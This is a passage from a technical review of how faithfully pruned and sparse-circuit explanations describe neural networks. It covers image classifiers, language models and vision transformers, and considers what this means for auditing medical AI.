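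The sepsis pathway {a} was wrong about patients from other wards, but {s, q} is wrong even about the image it is supposed to explain. Testing for necessity doesn't reveal the error either. Removing {s, q} leaves the score at 2, and so does removing {t, p}, because removing *t* turns *q* on. Checking the activations in the intact network does reveal the error, because *q* was zero there.

### Counting the silent neurons

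Khakzar and colleagues wrote a deliberately bad pruning algorithm to test whether this can happen in a real network. Starting from the full network, it estimates how much the output would change if each neuron were set to zero, by multiplying the neuron's activation by the slope of the output with respect to it. It removes the neurons with the lowest scores, recalculates, and repeats until the desired number remain. Ordinary pruning of this kind would remove inactive neurons first, because their scores are zero, but this algorithm keeps every neuron with a score of exactly zero. As active neurons are removed, some of the inactive neurons become active.

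The team ran the algorithm on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. At 90 per cent sparsity, about 69 per cent of the neurons it kept had been inactive before pruning. Because the algorithm was designed to find such pathways, the result proves that they exist but does not show how often a method not designed to find them would do so.

Distillation-guided routing is a fairer case. *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* introduced it in 2018 to find the units that matter for a single image. The method multiplies each unit's activation by a learned, non-negative gate and penalises the sum of the gates so that most shrink to zero. When Khakzar and colleagues started every gate at 1, as the 2018 paper had done, about 8 per cent of the neurons kept had been inactive before pruning. When they started the gates at random values between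 0 and 1, the pathways matched the originally active neurons much less closely. This is probably because gates of 1 leave the network unchanged, so the search starts from the network's original computation. The explanations depended on the starting value, which the 2018 paper did not discuss.

Anyone can repeat this check on a medical model by running the unpruned network once on the patient's scan and counting the neurons kept by pruning that have zero activation. A low count is weaker evidence than a high one because a neuron can be active before and after pruning but represent something different afterward, as has happened in pruned language models.

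Later work found the same problem outside pruning. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use the term "hidden pathways" for routes that are inactive on natural inputs but become active when an experimenter intervenes. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such routes in four language models, none of them medical, so they knew which interventions had produced the expected answer through the wrong route. Their detector holds later neurons within the range seen in normal runs and measures how much of the decision disappears. It separated right from wrong routes with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted route pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the AUC in the three larger models fell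 to between 0.39 and 0.70 (guessing gives 0.5). A count of silent neurons would presumably miss many of these cases too.

Hidden pathways may be rare unless a search rewards finding them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons active outside their normal range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, when a search could not use the model's main signal, about 30 per cent of its successes on one task relied on such activity. Pruning for the smallest sufficient pathway is also a search that rewards any pathway giving the right output.

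### Selecting neurons by contribution

Khakzar and colleagues proposed ranking neurons by their contribution to the intact network's output and keeping the top-ranked ones. Contribution has several definitions. The marginal effect is the change in output when one neuron is set to zero. The Shapley value averages that change over every combination of the other neurons in the layer being present or absent, which takes far too many runs for a real network, so the team used two approximations. One is the activation-times-slope estimate from the bad algorithm, without the sabotage. The other, integrated gradients, raises the layer's activations from zero to their actual values in small steps (50 here) and adds up the slopes along the way.

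These definitions disagree even in the four-node X-ray model:

| Measure of contribution | Printed text, *t* | Lung shadow, *s* |
|---|---|---|
| Exact marginal effect | 0 | 0 |
| Activation times slope | 3 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 0 |

The exact marginal effect of *t* is zero because *q* takes over when *t* is removed. The Shapley value gives the shadow half the credit because the shadow would have produced the same score without the text. That counterfactual is useful to know about the model, but it doesn't describe how the model scored this image. Both approximations that Khakzar and colleagues used pick out the text.

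Both methods also assign every silent neuron a contribution of zero, so the pathways they select pass the silent-neuron test automatically, and passing is no evidence in their favour. This is a problem in medicine, where the absence of a finding is often a reason for a diagnosis. If a neuron that detects fluid around the lung is silent, its silence may be part of why the model classified the scan as normal, but a method that measures contributions relative to zero activation cannot include that neuron in the pathway.

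Khakzar and colleagues turned their pathways into heatmaps to check them. For each image, they froze every neuron outside the pathway at its value for that image and calculated how strongly the output responded to each pixel through the pathway's neurons. They then ran three tests on the heatmaps.

Input degradation removes pixels, starting with the least important, and measures how much the output changes, so a lower score is better. On ImageNet photographs, integrated gradients scored 0.010 when applied to neurons and 0.041 when applied directly to pixels.

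In the weight randomisation test, the team replaced the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the last. Their heatmaps changed, as they should if they explain the trained network. Some well-known methods, such as guided backpropagation, produce much the same heatmap for a random network as for a trained one.

Remove-and-retrain addresses the objection that a network may fail on damaged images only because it was not trained on any. The team deleted the top-ranked 10 to 90 per cent of pixels, trained new networks on the damaged images, and checked whether accuracy fell. On a set of bird photographs, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.099 for integrated gradients on neurons and 0.242 for integrated gradients on pixels. A lower area is again better, because it means the deleted pixels carried information the new networks could not replace.

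This last test could mislead in medicine. If printed text and a lung shadow both predict pneumonia, a heatmap that correctly shows the model relying on the text will score badly, because the retrained network can use the shadow instead and stay accurate. The test measures whether the highlighted pixels hold information that is hard to find elsewhere in the image, not whether the original network used them.

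All three tests also measure the quality of the heatmap rather than the pathway behind it. Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method that doesn't select a pathway, scored 0.009 on input degradation and 0.096 on the bird photographs, about the same as the best of the new maps before smoothing. The results are good evidence that the selected neurons respond to relevant parts of the image, but they do not show that the pathway fully explains the decision.

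### Path attribution for Alzheimer's scans

More recent work scores the routes themselves, in some cases on medical images. In an ordinary network, each connection multiplies its input by a single weight. In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, each connection has a learned curve φ instead, and a node adds up the results:

node j = φ₁ⱼ(x₁) + φ₂ⱼ(x₂) + … + φₙⱼ(xₙ)

A researcher can plot any of these curves to see how one value affects the next. Murthy, Radhakrishnan and Sinha (2026), in *Interpreting Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Neuroimaging*, trained Kolmogorov-Arnold networks to recognise Alzheimer's disease in three public collections totalling 7,428 brain scans. Test accuracy was 93.24 per cent on OASIS, 81.85 per cent on ADNI and 91.25 per cent on Mendeley. They scored each curve and passed the scores along every route from input to output, which produced a total for each voxel (a three-dimensional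 pixel).

The result is one map for the whole trained network. It might reveal a fault that affects every patient, such as reliance on the edge of the image, but like P-NET's ranking, it can't help clinicians audit a single prediction.

Such a map also depends on how the curves are scored. One built-in rule, which *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Thermoelectric Materials Design* (2025) applies to materials, multiplies the absolute sizes of the curves' outputs along each route and then adds the products. Because this drops the signs, two routes that contribute +3 and −3 add 6 to an input's importance even though they cancel. *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* notes that scores based on size can also change when the inputs' coordinates are merely shifted.

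Murthy and colleagues report that their maps did as well as or better than other methods on deletion, insertion and sufficiency. Deletion removes the highest-ranked voxels first, which should quickly lower the model's confidence. Insertion adds them to an empty image, which should quickly raise it. Sufficiency measures how well the prediction is preserved when only the top-ranked voxels remain. Because these tests alter only the scan, they can show that a voxel matters but not which connections carry its influence. Mysore (2026), in *Temporal Functional Circuits*, tested the connections of a Kolmogorov-Arnold forecasting model directly by setting them to zero or removing their learned curves. The same could be done with the Alzheimer's networks.

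The maps highlighted parts of the corpus callosum, the corona radiata, the caudate nuclei, the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporal lobe, which Murthy and colleagues describe as consistent with the literature on Alzheimer's disease. This is some evidence that the networks do not depend mainly on something outside the brain. But the list covers much of the brain, and without a control, such as maps from networks trained on shuffled diagnoses, it is unclear how much agreement to expect by chance.

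A heatmap that marks the right region does not show which feature of that region the network relies on. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained a conventional image network on 990 ADNI scans from patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from matched controls. With the skull removed by software, accuracy was 81.63 per cent. When they also reduced the scans to pure black and white, which erases nearly all the contrast between grey and white matter, accuracy at one threshold was 81.56 per cent. The heatmaps stayed fairly similar, correlating at 0.51 to 0.58 with those from the greyscale skull-stripped scans, compared with 0.13 for a network trained on scans that included the skull.

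Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on the brain outline that skull removal created, and they call this a shortcut. The outline may be partly a legitimate sign, since Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and the black-and-white images preserved that shrinkage. Either way, a neurologist who saw a highlighted temporal lobe might assume that the network had detected a change in the tissue when it had only used the outline. Retraining the Kolmogorov-Arnold networks on black-and-white scans would show whether their maps have the same ambiguity.

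### Contributions of whole paths

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of scoring individual routes that keeps their signs. The method changes the input gradually from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image. At each step it multiplies the slopes along a route, and the route's contribution is the total over all steps. The contributions of all routes add up exactly to the difference between the outputs on the image and on the baseline.

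For the sepsis patient with a = b = c = 1 and a baseline of all zeros, the three routes would contribute 2, 3 and −3, which would show the cancellation that the pathway {a} hid.

The effects of ablating routes one at a time need not add up to the network's output. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes d = a + b − ab through four routes, two direct and two through the product. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, but removing each route in turn gives effects of 1, 1, −1 and −1. These add up to 0 because removing either product route removes the whole product, which is therefore counted twice. The path contributions are 1, 1, −½ and −½, which add up to 1. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the contributions of the 100 strongest routes through one neuron closely followed the effects of replacing the signals on those routes.

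That neuron was active on images of the digit 3 but had almost no net effect on the score for "3". Liu and colleagues traced the 16,384 routes leading from it and found strong positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled. Ranking neurons by net contribution would have left it out.

The results depend on the baseline. When grey, white or average images replaced the black baseline, the strongest routes mostly stayed the same, but on a few images nearly all of them changed sign. For a brain scan, a blank image and an average healthy brain would both be reasonable baselines, and a neurologist would need to know which one the explanation used. A neuron that is inactive on the patient's scan can also receive credit if it was active at some step between the baseline and the scan, so these contributions explain the change between two images, not only the network's state on one of them.

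The number of routes is a greater obstacle for clinicians. Liu and colleagues found the 100,000 strongest of about 10²⁸ routes in a 12-layer digit network in 11 minutes on a laptop. In a three-layer network, fewer than 0.1 per cent of about 1.6 billion routes accounted for half the output, but that could still be more than a million routes.

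## Small circuits in language models trained with few connections

An ordinary network contains so many routes because almost every node connects to every node in the next layer. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with few connections and traced some of their pathways from the first word to the answer, one weight at a time. None of the work in this section used clinical data; the models predict the next piece of text in Python code, simple stories, web pages or formal proofs. The work matters for medicine because it is one of the fullest attempts to build a network whose pathways a person can read, and because other researchers have since checked whether the model uses those pathways.

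### Training with one weight in a thousand

The models are transformers, the standard design for language models. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token has a row of channels, which are numbers that every layer can read and add to. Attention heads copy information from one token's channels to another's. Gao and colleagues started with a dense network and gradually tightened the limit on nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training, until only about 1 in 1,000 weights in the sparsest models were nonzero. A neuron in such a network can read from only a few channels, which makes it harder for training to spread one concept across many channels.

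Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse ones will ever match the most capable systems. Making a model of fixed size sparser also makes it worse at predicting code. Making the network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved its predictions and simplified its circuits. The team has not yet managed to keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

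### Learning which nodes to keep

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one, it must close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, to match the mark that opened it. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task they gave every node *i* a number τᵢ. A node stays on if τᵢ is positive, and otherwise its activation is fixed at its average over the training text. They then adjusted the numbers to minimise

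task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where a larger c gives a smaller circuit. An on-off switch has no slope for training to follow, so they used the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve in its place. They usually aimed for a task loss of 0.15, at which a circuit gives the right continuation a probability of about 86 per cent on a typical example.

The task loss compares the circuit's answers with the right ones, whereas pruning in the previous section's image classifiers compared the reduced network with the intact one. A circuit can therefore reach the target by giving the right answers, even if it doesn't resemble the model. The team also had a lot of freedom in the search. They tried 256 combinations of settings for each model and task, and after pruning they rescaled and shifted the output scores to correct the circuit's confidence. They say it is unclear whether that last step is justified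 in general.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) compares sparse and dense models matched on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts code in general. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's. The circuits were sufficient, since they reached the target loss with every other node fixed at its average. They were also necessary, since ablating a circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance. The paper makes both claims for the circuit that closes quotation marks.

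The circuits make up a tiny fraction of the network, so removing the same number of nodes at random would probably do little harm. A stricter control, which Li and Subramani used, would be to remove the circuits for other tasks and see whether that does less damage.

### How the model closes a quotation mark

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections and works in two steps. In the first step, two neurons in an early layer respond to the token that opens the string. One, a detector, is positive for either kind of mark. The other, a classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

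In the second step, an attention head carries the type of mark forward to the end of the string. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight w, which depends on how well a "key" computed from that token matches a "query" computed from the current one. It then adds up a "value" v from each token:

output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The head's key comes from the detector, so the head attends mainly to the opening quotation mark and largely ignores the text in between. Its value comes from the classifier, so its output is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one, and the model writes the matching mark.

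Gao and colleagues checked parts of this account separately. For instance, the query seemed to stay the same regardless of the text. When they fixed it at a constant over the whole training corpus, the model's loss rose by 0.000026. Setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147.

The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in the training text, so their labels hold for this task but not for everything the model does.

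The team chose three circuits that looked simple and analysed them by hand. Each took one researcher about a day, including time to delete nodes that the pruning had missed. They only partly explained the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. A clinical model would need this work once for each kind of decision rather than for each patient, but making a diagnosis is likely to involve far more computation than choosing a quotation mark.

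### Predicting an error before seeing it

The bracket-counting circuit decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. A flat list such as [1, 2 needs one, and a nested list such as [[1, 2 needs two. An attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far, which gives roughly

depth signal = opening brackets seen / tokens seen

A second head works as a threshold. If the signal is high enough, the model writes two closing brackets.

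The signal depends on the length of the text as well as the number of opening brackets. Suppose the model treats a list as nested when the signal is above 0.15. After 10 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket gives 0.1 and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. After 20 tokens, the nested list also gives 0.1, and the model should wrongly close it with a single bracket. A stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite error by making a flat list look nested.

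Gao and colleagues found both errors. The unpruned model failed on long nested lists, and its failures correlated with the strength of the channel carrying the depth signal. A comment containing unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list with two brackets.

This successful prediction is better evidence for the circuit than its success on the original task. Pruning selected the circuit for giving right answers on that task, so success there was partly guaranteed, but it was not selected to predict failures on long lists. The prediction also concerned the intact model, so a side effect of ablation cannot explain the result. Errors are also more distinctive than right answers, because any sound method of counting brackets works on short lists, but few would fail both on long lists and after a stray bracket. The sepsis pathway {a} would have failed such a test, since its predictions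 go wrong outside the test hospital.

Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may count brackets in the same way, or long lists may be hard for small models for several reasons. If the second explanation is right, the prediction was a weaker test than it seems. The sparse model's errors were linked to one channel, which makes that explanation less likely for that model.

Clinicians could run a test of this kind without ablating anything. If a pathway in a chest X-ray model indicated that the model averages signs of fluid over the whole image, the model should miss a small collection of fluid on a widely framed film. A radiologist could check this with a few such films.

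### A circuit for a task the model never learned

In 2026 a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, a mentored research scheme at another AI company, repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. The original finding mostly held up. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, ending a sentence with a question mark or a full stop, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable, but four checks suggested they did not match what the model was doing.

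The first check used a nonsense task. The model normally continues a sentence about Rita with "she" and one about Leo with "he". The researcher instead pruned it to write "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's, a rule it would not have learned from stories. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 per cent accurate. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for similar accuracy, so the larger circuit was some sign of a problem. Still, anyone who saw only the small circuit and its high accuracy would have concluded that the model had learned the nonsense rule.

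This can happen because choosing which nodes to keep is a form of training. A large network has so many possible combinations of nodes that some will perform tasks the whole network does not. Earlier researchers had found masks that did well on image tasks in networks with random weights. A test of necessity would presumably expose the nonsense circuit, because ablation cannot remove an ability the full model lacks.

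The second check compared attention in the full and pruned models. In the full model, one head attended strongly from the end of the sentence to the person's name. In the pruned model, the same head spread its attention evenly over every word because pruning had removed all its query and key nodes. The circuit still worked because the head's remaining value nodes responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Someone reading the circuit would not have learned that the head attended strongly to the name in the full model.

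Third, pruning changed the roles of some nodes, which a count of silent neurons could miss. One node in a circuit for the question task separated questions from other sentences in the pruned model but not in the full one. Another indicated the gender of the first person mentioned, but only after pruning. Labels for nodes in a clinical pathway therefore have to come from the nodes' activations in the full model.

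The fourth check revealed the failures on "him" and "her" described in the first section. For example, "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" should continue with "him". Because the pruning used only sentences about one man and one woman, two rules fitted the data equally well.

| First person | Second person | Rule 1: match the first person | Rule 2: opposite of the second person | Used for pruning |
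|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | yes |
| Rita | Peter | her | her | yes |
| Leo | Peter | him | her | no |
| Rita | Mia | her | him | no |

The full model was right on 89 per cent of mixed sentences and 81 per cent of sentences about two men or two women, so it must mostly have used something like the first rule. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times, changing only the random seed, and kept the 77 runs that reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule, so the rule a circuit appeared to reveal depended only on chance.

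A hospital's data could leave the same ambiguity, for example when a portable scanner's printed text and a lung shadow always appear together.

Gao and colleagues replaced removed nodes with their average values, but the replication mostly set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. The researcher later acknowledged that using averages might have been more faithful, although this would have required about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. Some of the four failures might therefore be milder under the original method.

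Gao and colleagues defended mean ablation by arguing that pushing a network into an abnormal state should harm its performance much more often than help it. That is plausible when ablations are chosen without regard to the score, but pruning selects ablations by their effect on the score, so it tends to find the cases where an abnormal state helps.

### How normalisation amplifies the surviving nodes

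The replication also found that normalisation makes small circuits look better than they are. Normalisation steps in a transformer divide a layer's activations by their overall size. Removing nodes reduces that size, so the division scales up the remaining activations.

Suppose that just before the last normalisation, the activations have a part of size c that favours the right answer and an unrelated part of size r. Apart from a constant, the model's score for the right answer is

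c / √(c² + r²)

In the full model, ten nodes each contribute 0.3 to c, so c = 3. If r = 4, the score is 3/5 = 0.6. Suppose pruning keeps only one of the ten nodes, along with enough of the rest of the model to make r = 0.1. The score is then 0.3/√0.1, or about 0.95, so the circuit is more confident than the full model even though it has only a tenth of the evidence.

The remedy is to run the full model first, record the size it divides by at each normalisation step, and make the pruned model use the same numbers. When the researcher did this, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. In the larger of two models, they also did better on sentences about two people of the same gender. In the smaller model they did worse, which the researcher found surprising, so the amplification cannot be the only cause of unfaithful circuits. (The same safeguard matters for the pruned vision transformers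 in the next section, where *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compares circuits at matched fidelity.)

### Ablating random and adversarial subsets

The researcher blames the pruning algorithm for these failures and draws no conclusion about sparse training. On this view, the next step is to find a good measure of faithfulness, build it into the pruning, and check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Such a measure is hard to find; the researcher tried listing the 20 nodes whose individual removal most damaged the full model and counting how many were in the circuit. Every circuit examined scored badly, but many of the missing nodes had no obvious meaning and may only have kept activations in their normal range.

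Commenters on the replication suggested changing the ablation instead. One, who works on splitting up the weights of language models, had seen similar failures and thought they happened because the search can switch off many nodes at once. It can then choose nodes whose effects cancel, as *b* and *c* do in the sepsis model, and get almost any answer from the few nodes left on. The commenter proposed the stricter test from the first section, which ablates random subsets of the ignored nodes or searches for the most damaging ones (adversarial ablation). The commenter expected this to make the normalisation safeguard unnecessary, presumably because activations stay closer to their normal size when some of the ignored nodes are left on.

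Bushnaq and colleagues compared these kinds of ablation on their small language model. They split each weight matrix into simple parts and looked for the parts that make the model write "her" after "The princess lost". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched once with all the ignored parts switched off together and once with random and adversarial ablation.

| Treatment of the ignored parts | "Her", 6-part circuit | "Her", 150-part circuit |
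|---|---|---|
| All switched off together | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Reduced by random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Reduced by the most damaging amounts found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit is easy to understand. One route carries forward the information that "princess" is female, and another detects that a pronoun may follow "lost". The circuit still works when "lady" replaces "princess". But it is much more confident than the full model, and it fails completely under adversarial ablation. Random ablation did not expose the problem, which suggests that the milder of the two proposals may not be enough.

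In Bushnaq and colleagues' second example, the full model predicts a closing angle bracket after the text "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the output of the second of its four attention layers at the last token cuts this to 0.015. But when they removed the same output from the larger circuit, with everything outside the circuit turned off, the probability stayed close to 1. A researcher using the ordinary method, which tests only the isolated circuit, would have wrongly concluded that the layer didn't matter.

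Bushnaq and colleagues think these results cast some doubt on the circuits found by most other methods. Their own alternative is hard to use because nobody could be expected to read 150 parts to learn why a model wrote one word. Even that circuit lost some accuracy under attack. The commenter's group keeps the adversary from exploiting noise by restricting it to one set of removals for a whole batch of inputs, rather than letting it tailor the damage to each one. Clinical developers would face the same choice between a short pathway that leaves out much of the computation and a longer one that a doctor has no time to read.

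### How far circuits depend on the analyst's choices

Even without an adversary, a circuit's score can depend on small choices in how it is measured. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* retested a circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small, which completes a sentence with the right name. In the original evaluation, the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the full model's preference for that name. Other reasonable methods, such as ablating connections instead of nodes, gave scores above 100 per cent or below zero.

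Scores also varied widely between sentences under a single method, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual examples, which are what matter in a clinical audit.

The choice of circuit is also unstable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reran a standard search method, changing only the order in which it examined the attention heads within each layer, and found substantially different circuits. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked what such instability would mean for a regulator. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk systems work, and two competent analysts of the same system should file compatible accounts.

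Mahale searched GPT-2 small for the same name-completion circuit under 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software. About half the combinations produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were responsible and how widely the work was spread. Two circuits chosen at random led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time, and the median pair shared only 4 per cent of their connections. The most common statement placed the computation in the early layers, and the second most common in the late layers.

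Standardising the measure used to score circuits, which was the most influential setting, reduced the disagreement only to 59.4 per cent. Much of the remaining disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, the disagreement was about 27 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for random sets of connections, so the searches were finding real structure. A regulator would still have little reason to accept any one circuit as the explanation.

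These circuits may be different descriptions of the same computation, as the title of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests. Mahale tested this for GPT-2 small and found almost no agreement in how the circuits behaved (a kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) leaves open a middle position, in which a stable core carries most of the effect and only the less important connections vary.

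GPT-2 small is a dense model, so sparse training might reduce the problem. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested dense and sparse versions of one transformer on simple logical proofs. A dense model and one with 75 per cent of its weights at zero appeared to share a circuit under some comparisons but not others. The two models shared few groups of connections, in some cases hardly more than expected by chance. Their ten most important attention heads overlapped heavily, but the overlap was much smaller when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally ranked heads at random.

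The same study contains one of the better results for sparse models. Some proofs needed a single logical rule and others a combination of rules. Sheng and Fu removed the components of a sparse model that appeared only in the circuits for combined proofs. Accuracy fell on those proofs but was largely unchanged on single-rule proofs. Li and Subramani had rarely found such specific damage in dense models. A comparable result in medicine would be if removing a pathway impaired a model's diagnosis of pneumonia complicated by heart failure but not its diagnosis of either condition alone.

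Researchers can also make the search more stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a procedure for image classifiers that combines many searches with random deletions. Across 40 random seeds, circuits overlapped by more than 95 per cent even for the least stable image categories. This would help with documentation, since two analysts would file nearly the same account. Both accounts could still be wrong, however, as P-NET networks trained on shuffled labels also gave consistent scores.

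### Sparse connections without sparse training

Hospitals are more likely to have a dense model already than to have the budget to train a sparse one. In a first attempt to address this, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar edit on a different task had a weaker effect.

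A cheaper approach appeared in August 2026. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse ones, A and B. If h is the input to the layer, then

hW ≈ (h·A₁)B₁ + (h·A₂)B₂ + … + (h·Aₘ)Bₘ

where Aᵢ is a column of A and Bᵢ a row of B. Each term is a small unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so researchers can ablate it separately.

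Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and processing matrices in GPT-2 small with sparse versions, then fine-tuned the remaining nonzero values. The resulting model predicted text about as well as a sparse model they had trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights (a loss of 3.44 versus 3.45), and it used less than 1 per cent as much training text.

They then compared circuits on four tasks. The methods did about equally well on two. On the other two, including name completion, ablating the circuits of the model trained from scratch barely hurt performance or even improved it, so those circuits were not necessary. The decomposed model's circuits passed on all four tasks.

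This doesn't contradict the necessity results of Gao and colleagues, because the comparison model was much less sparse. About 68 per cent of its weights were zero, compared with 99.9 per cent in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. Yan and colleagues also had not restricted its activations. They chose circuits by ranking units with a quick estimate of each one's effect, whereas Gao and colleagues had found that a learned mask gives much smaller circuits. The result still shows that sparse weights alone do not guarantee that a circuit found by a standard method will be necessary.

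The decomposition shares some weaknesses with the methods it might replace. Its main tests fix all the unselected units at their averages together, the kind of ablation that Bushnaq and colleagues found misleading. The circuits also describe the approximation AB, which may disagree with the original model on some inputs even when the two are equally accurate overall. Yan and colleagues warn that their tests may not cover rare, safety-relevant cases. Before using such a circuit to audit a diagnostic model, a developer would need to compare the original and the approximation on individual unusual patients.

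## Pruned vision transformers: fewer weights, but no simpler decisions

A hospital could prune a model that already works instead of paying for sparse training. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Siyu Zhang of the University of Texas at Austin tested whether pruning makes an image classifier easier to understand. The study used vision transformers, which cut an image into small patches and process them much as a language model processes words. The models classified everyday photographs from the ImageNet collection, not medical images, but developers could prune a radiology model the same way and apply the same controls.

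Zhang's IMPACT evaluation examines a model at four levels: single neurons, whole layers (through the features of a sparse autoencoder), circuits for one class of image, and heatmaps. Results at one level poorly predicted results at the others. Across 100 classes, the change in circuit size after pruning had a correlation of at most 0.15 with the change in heatmap quality, so a developer who reports smaller circuits has not shown that the heatmaps improved.

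### A dense model with the same extra training

Most of the experiments used DeiT-III B/16, a transformer with 12 layers that contain about 85 million weights. The main pruning method, Wanda, gives each weight a score,

score = |weight| × typical size of the input it multiplies

and sets the lowest-scoring weights leading into each node to zero. Zhang then trained the pruned model for two more passes over the ImageNet photographs to recover some of the lost accuracy.

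That extra training changes the model too, so a pruned model can differ from the original for reasons unrelated to pruning. To separate the two effects, Zhang gave an unpruned copy the same extra training.

| | Original dense model | Dense model, extra training | 70% of weights removed, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% |
| How well important late neurons single out a class (0.5 is chance) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
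| Average confidence | 0.775 | 0.889 | 0.857 |
| Heatmap insertion score (higher is better) | 0.599 | 0.708 | 0.662 |

In every row but the first, the choice of comparison reverses the apparent effect of pruning. The pruned model has less selective neurons and better heatmaps than the original model, but slightly more selective neurons and worse heatmaps than the dense model with extra training. The extra training also accounts for most of the loss of accuracy (2.1 of the 3.3 percentage points).

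The small gain in selectivity didn't extend to a second model, DeiT-B, where pruning made the neurons less selective than those of the retrained dense model. The autoencoder features of both models also became worse at singling out classes after pruning, although part of that may be because the autoencoders reconstructed the pruned models' activations less accurately.

Zhang also restored some pruned models by distillation, which trains the pruned model to copy the dense model's predictions instead of the correct labels. The original dense model is a fair comparison for these models, because training it to copy its own predictions would barely change it.

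### Making the circuits comparable

Zhang used the same learned switches and mean ablation as Gao and colleagues to search for circuits in DeiT-III, which has 74,160 nodes in this scheme. Each circuit's only task was to distinguish photographs of one class, such as toucans, from all others.

The search scored each circuit on how well it matched the model's own decisions, including its mistakes. Training circuits on the correct labels instead is misleading, as Zhang showed by training them on a rule the model did not have. Each circuit had to give the output for one class when shown images of an unrelated class, such as "toucan" for a school bus. Circuits with 19 per cent of the dense model's nodes learned such swaps and gave the swapped label for 92.9 per cent of new images. With ordinary labels, the circuits of a model with 90 per cent of its weights removed scored 90.4 per cent at recognising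 their classes, against 82.6 per cent for the model itself, so a radiologist reading such a circuit would overestimate the model's competence.

Layer normalisation needed a control as well, because it can amplify the few nodes that remain in a circuit, as *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* found in language models. Zhang's remedy was to divide the circuit's activations by

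max(spread in the full model, spread in the circuit)

If the full model's activations have a spread of 5 and the circuit's have a spread of 0.5, this clamp divides by 5. Always dividing by the full model's spread would be simpler, but removing nodes sometimes increases the spread, and the values then explode because the divisor is too small. When Zhang tried this simpler method, nine circuits collapsed to zero nodes during the search.

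The circuits also had to be equally good copies of their models, since a larger circuit can usually copy more. Simple agreement is a poor measure of this because a badly damaged model rarely recognises the class at all, and a circuit can agree with it by nearly always answering "no". Zhang used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

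Suppose a dense model and its circuit each label 50 of 100 images "toucan", and they agree on 90 images. Two unrelated models that each used that label half the time would agree on about 50 by chance, so κ is (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80. Now suppose a heavily pruned model and its circuit each label only 10 images "toucan" and again agree on 90. Chance agreement is now 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ is only 0.44. The first circuit matches 45 of its model's 50 "toucan" labels, while the second matches 5 of 10. A circuit that never used the label would also agree with the pruned model on 90 images, but its κ would be zero.

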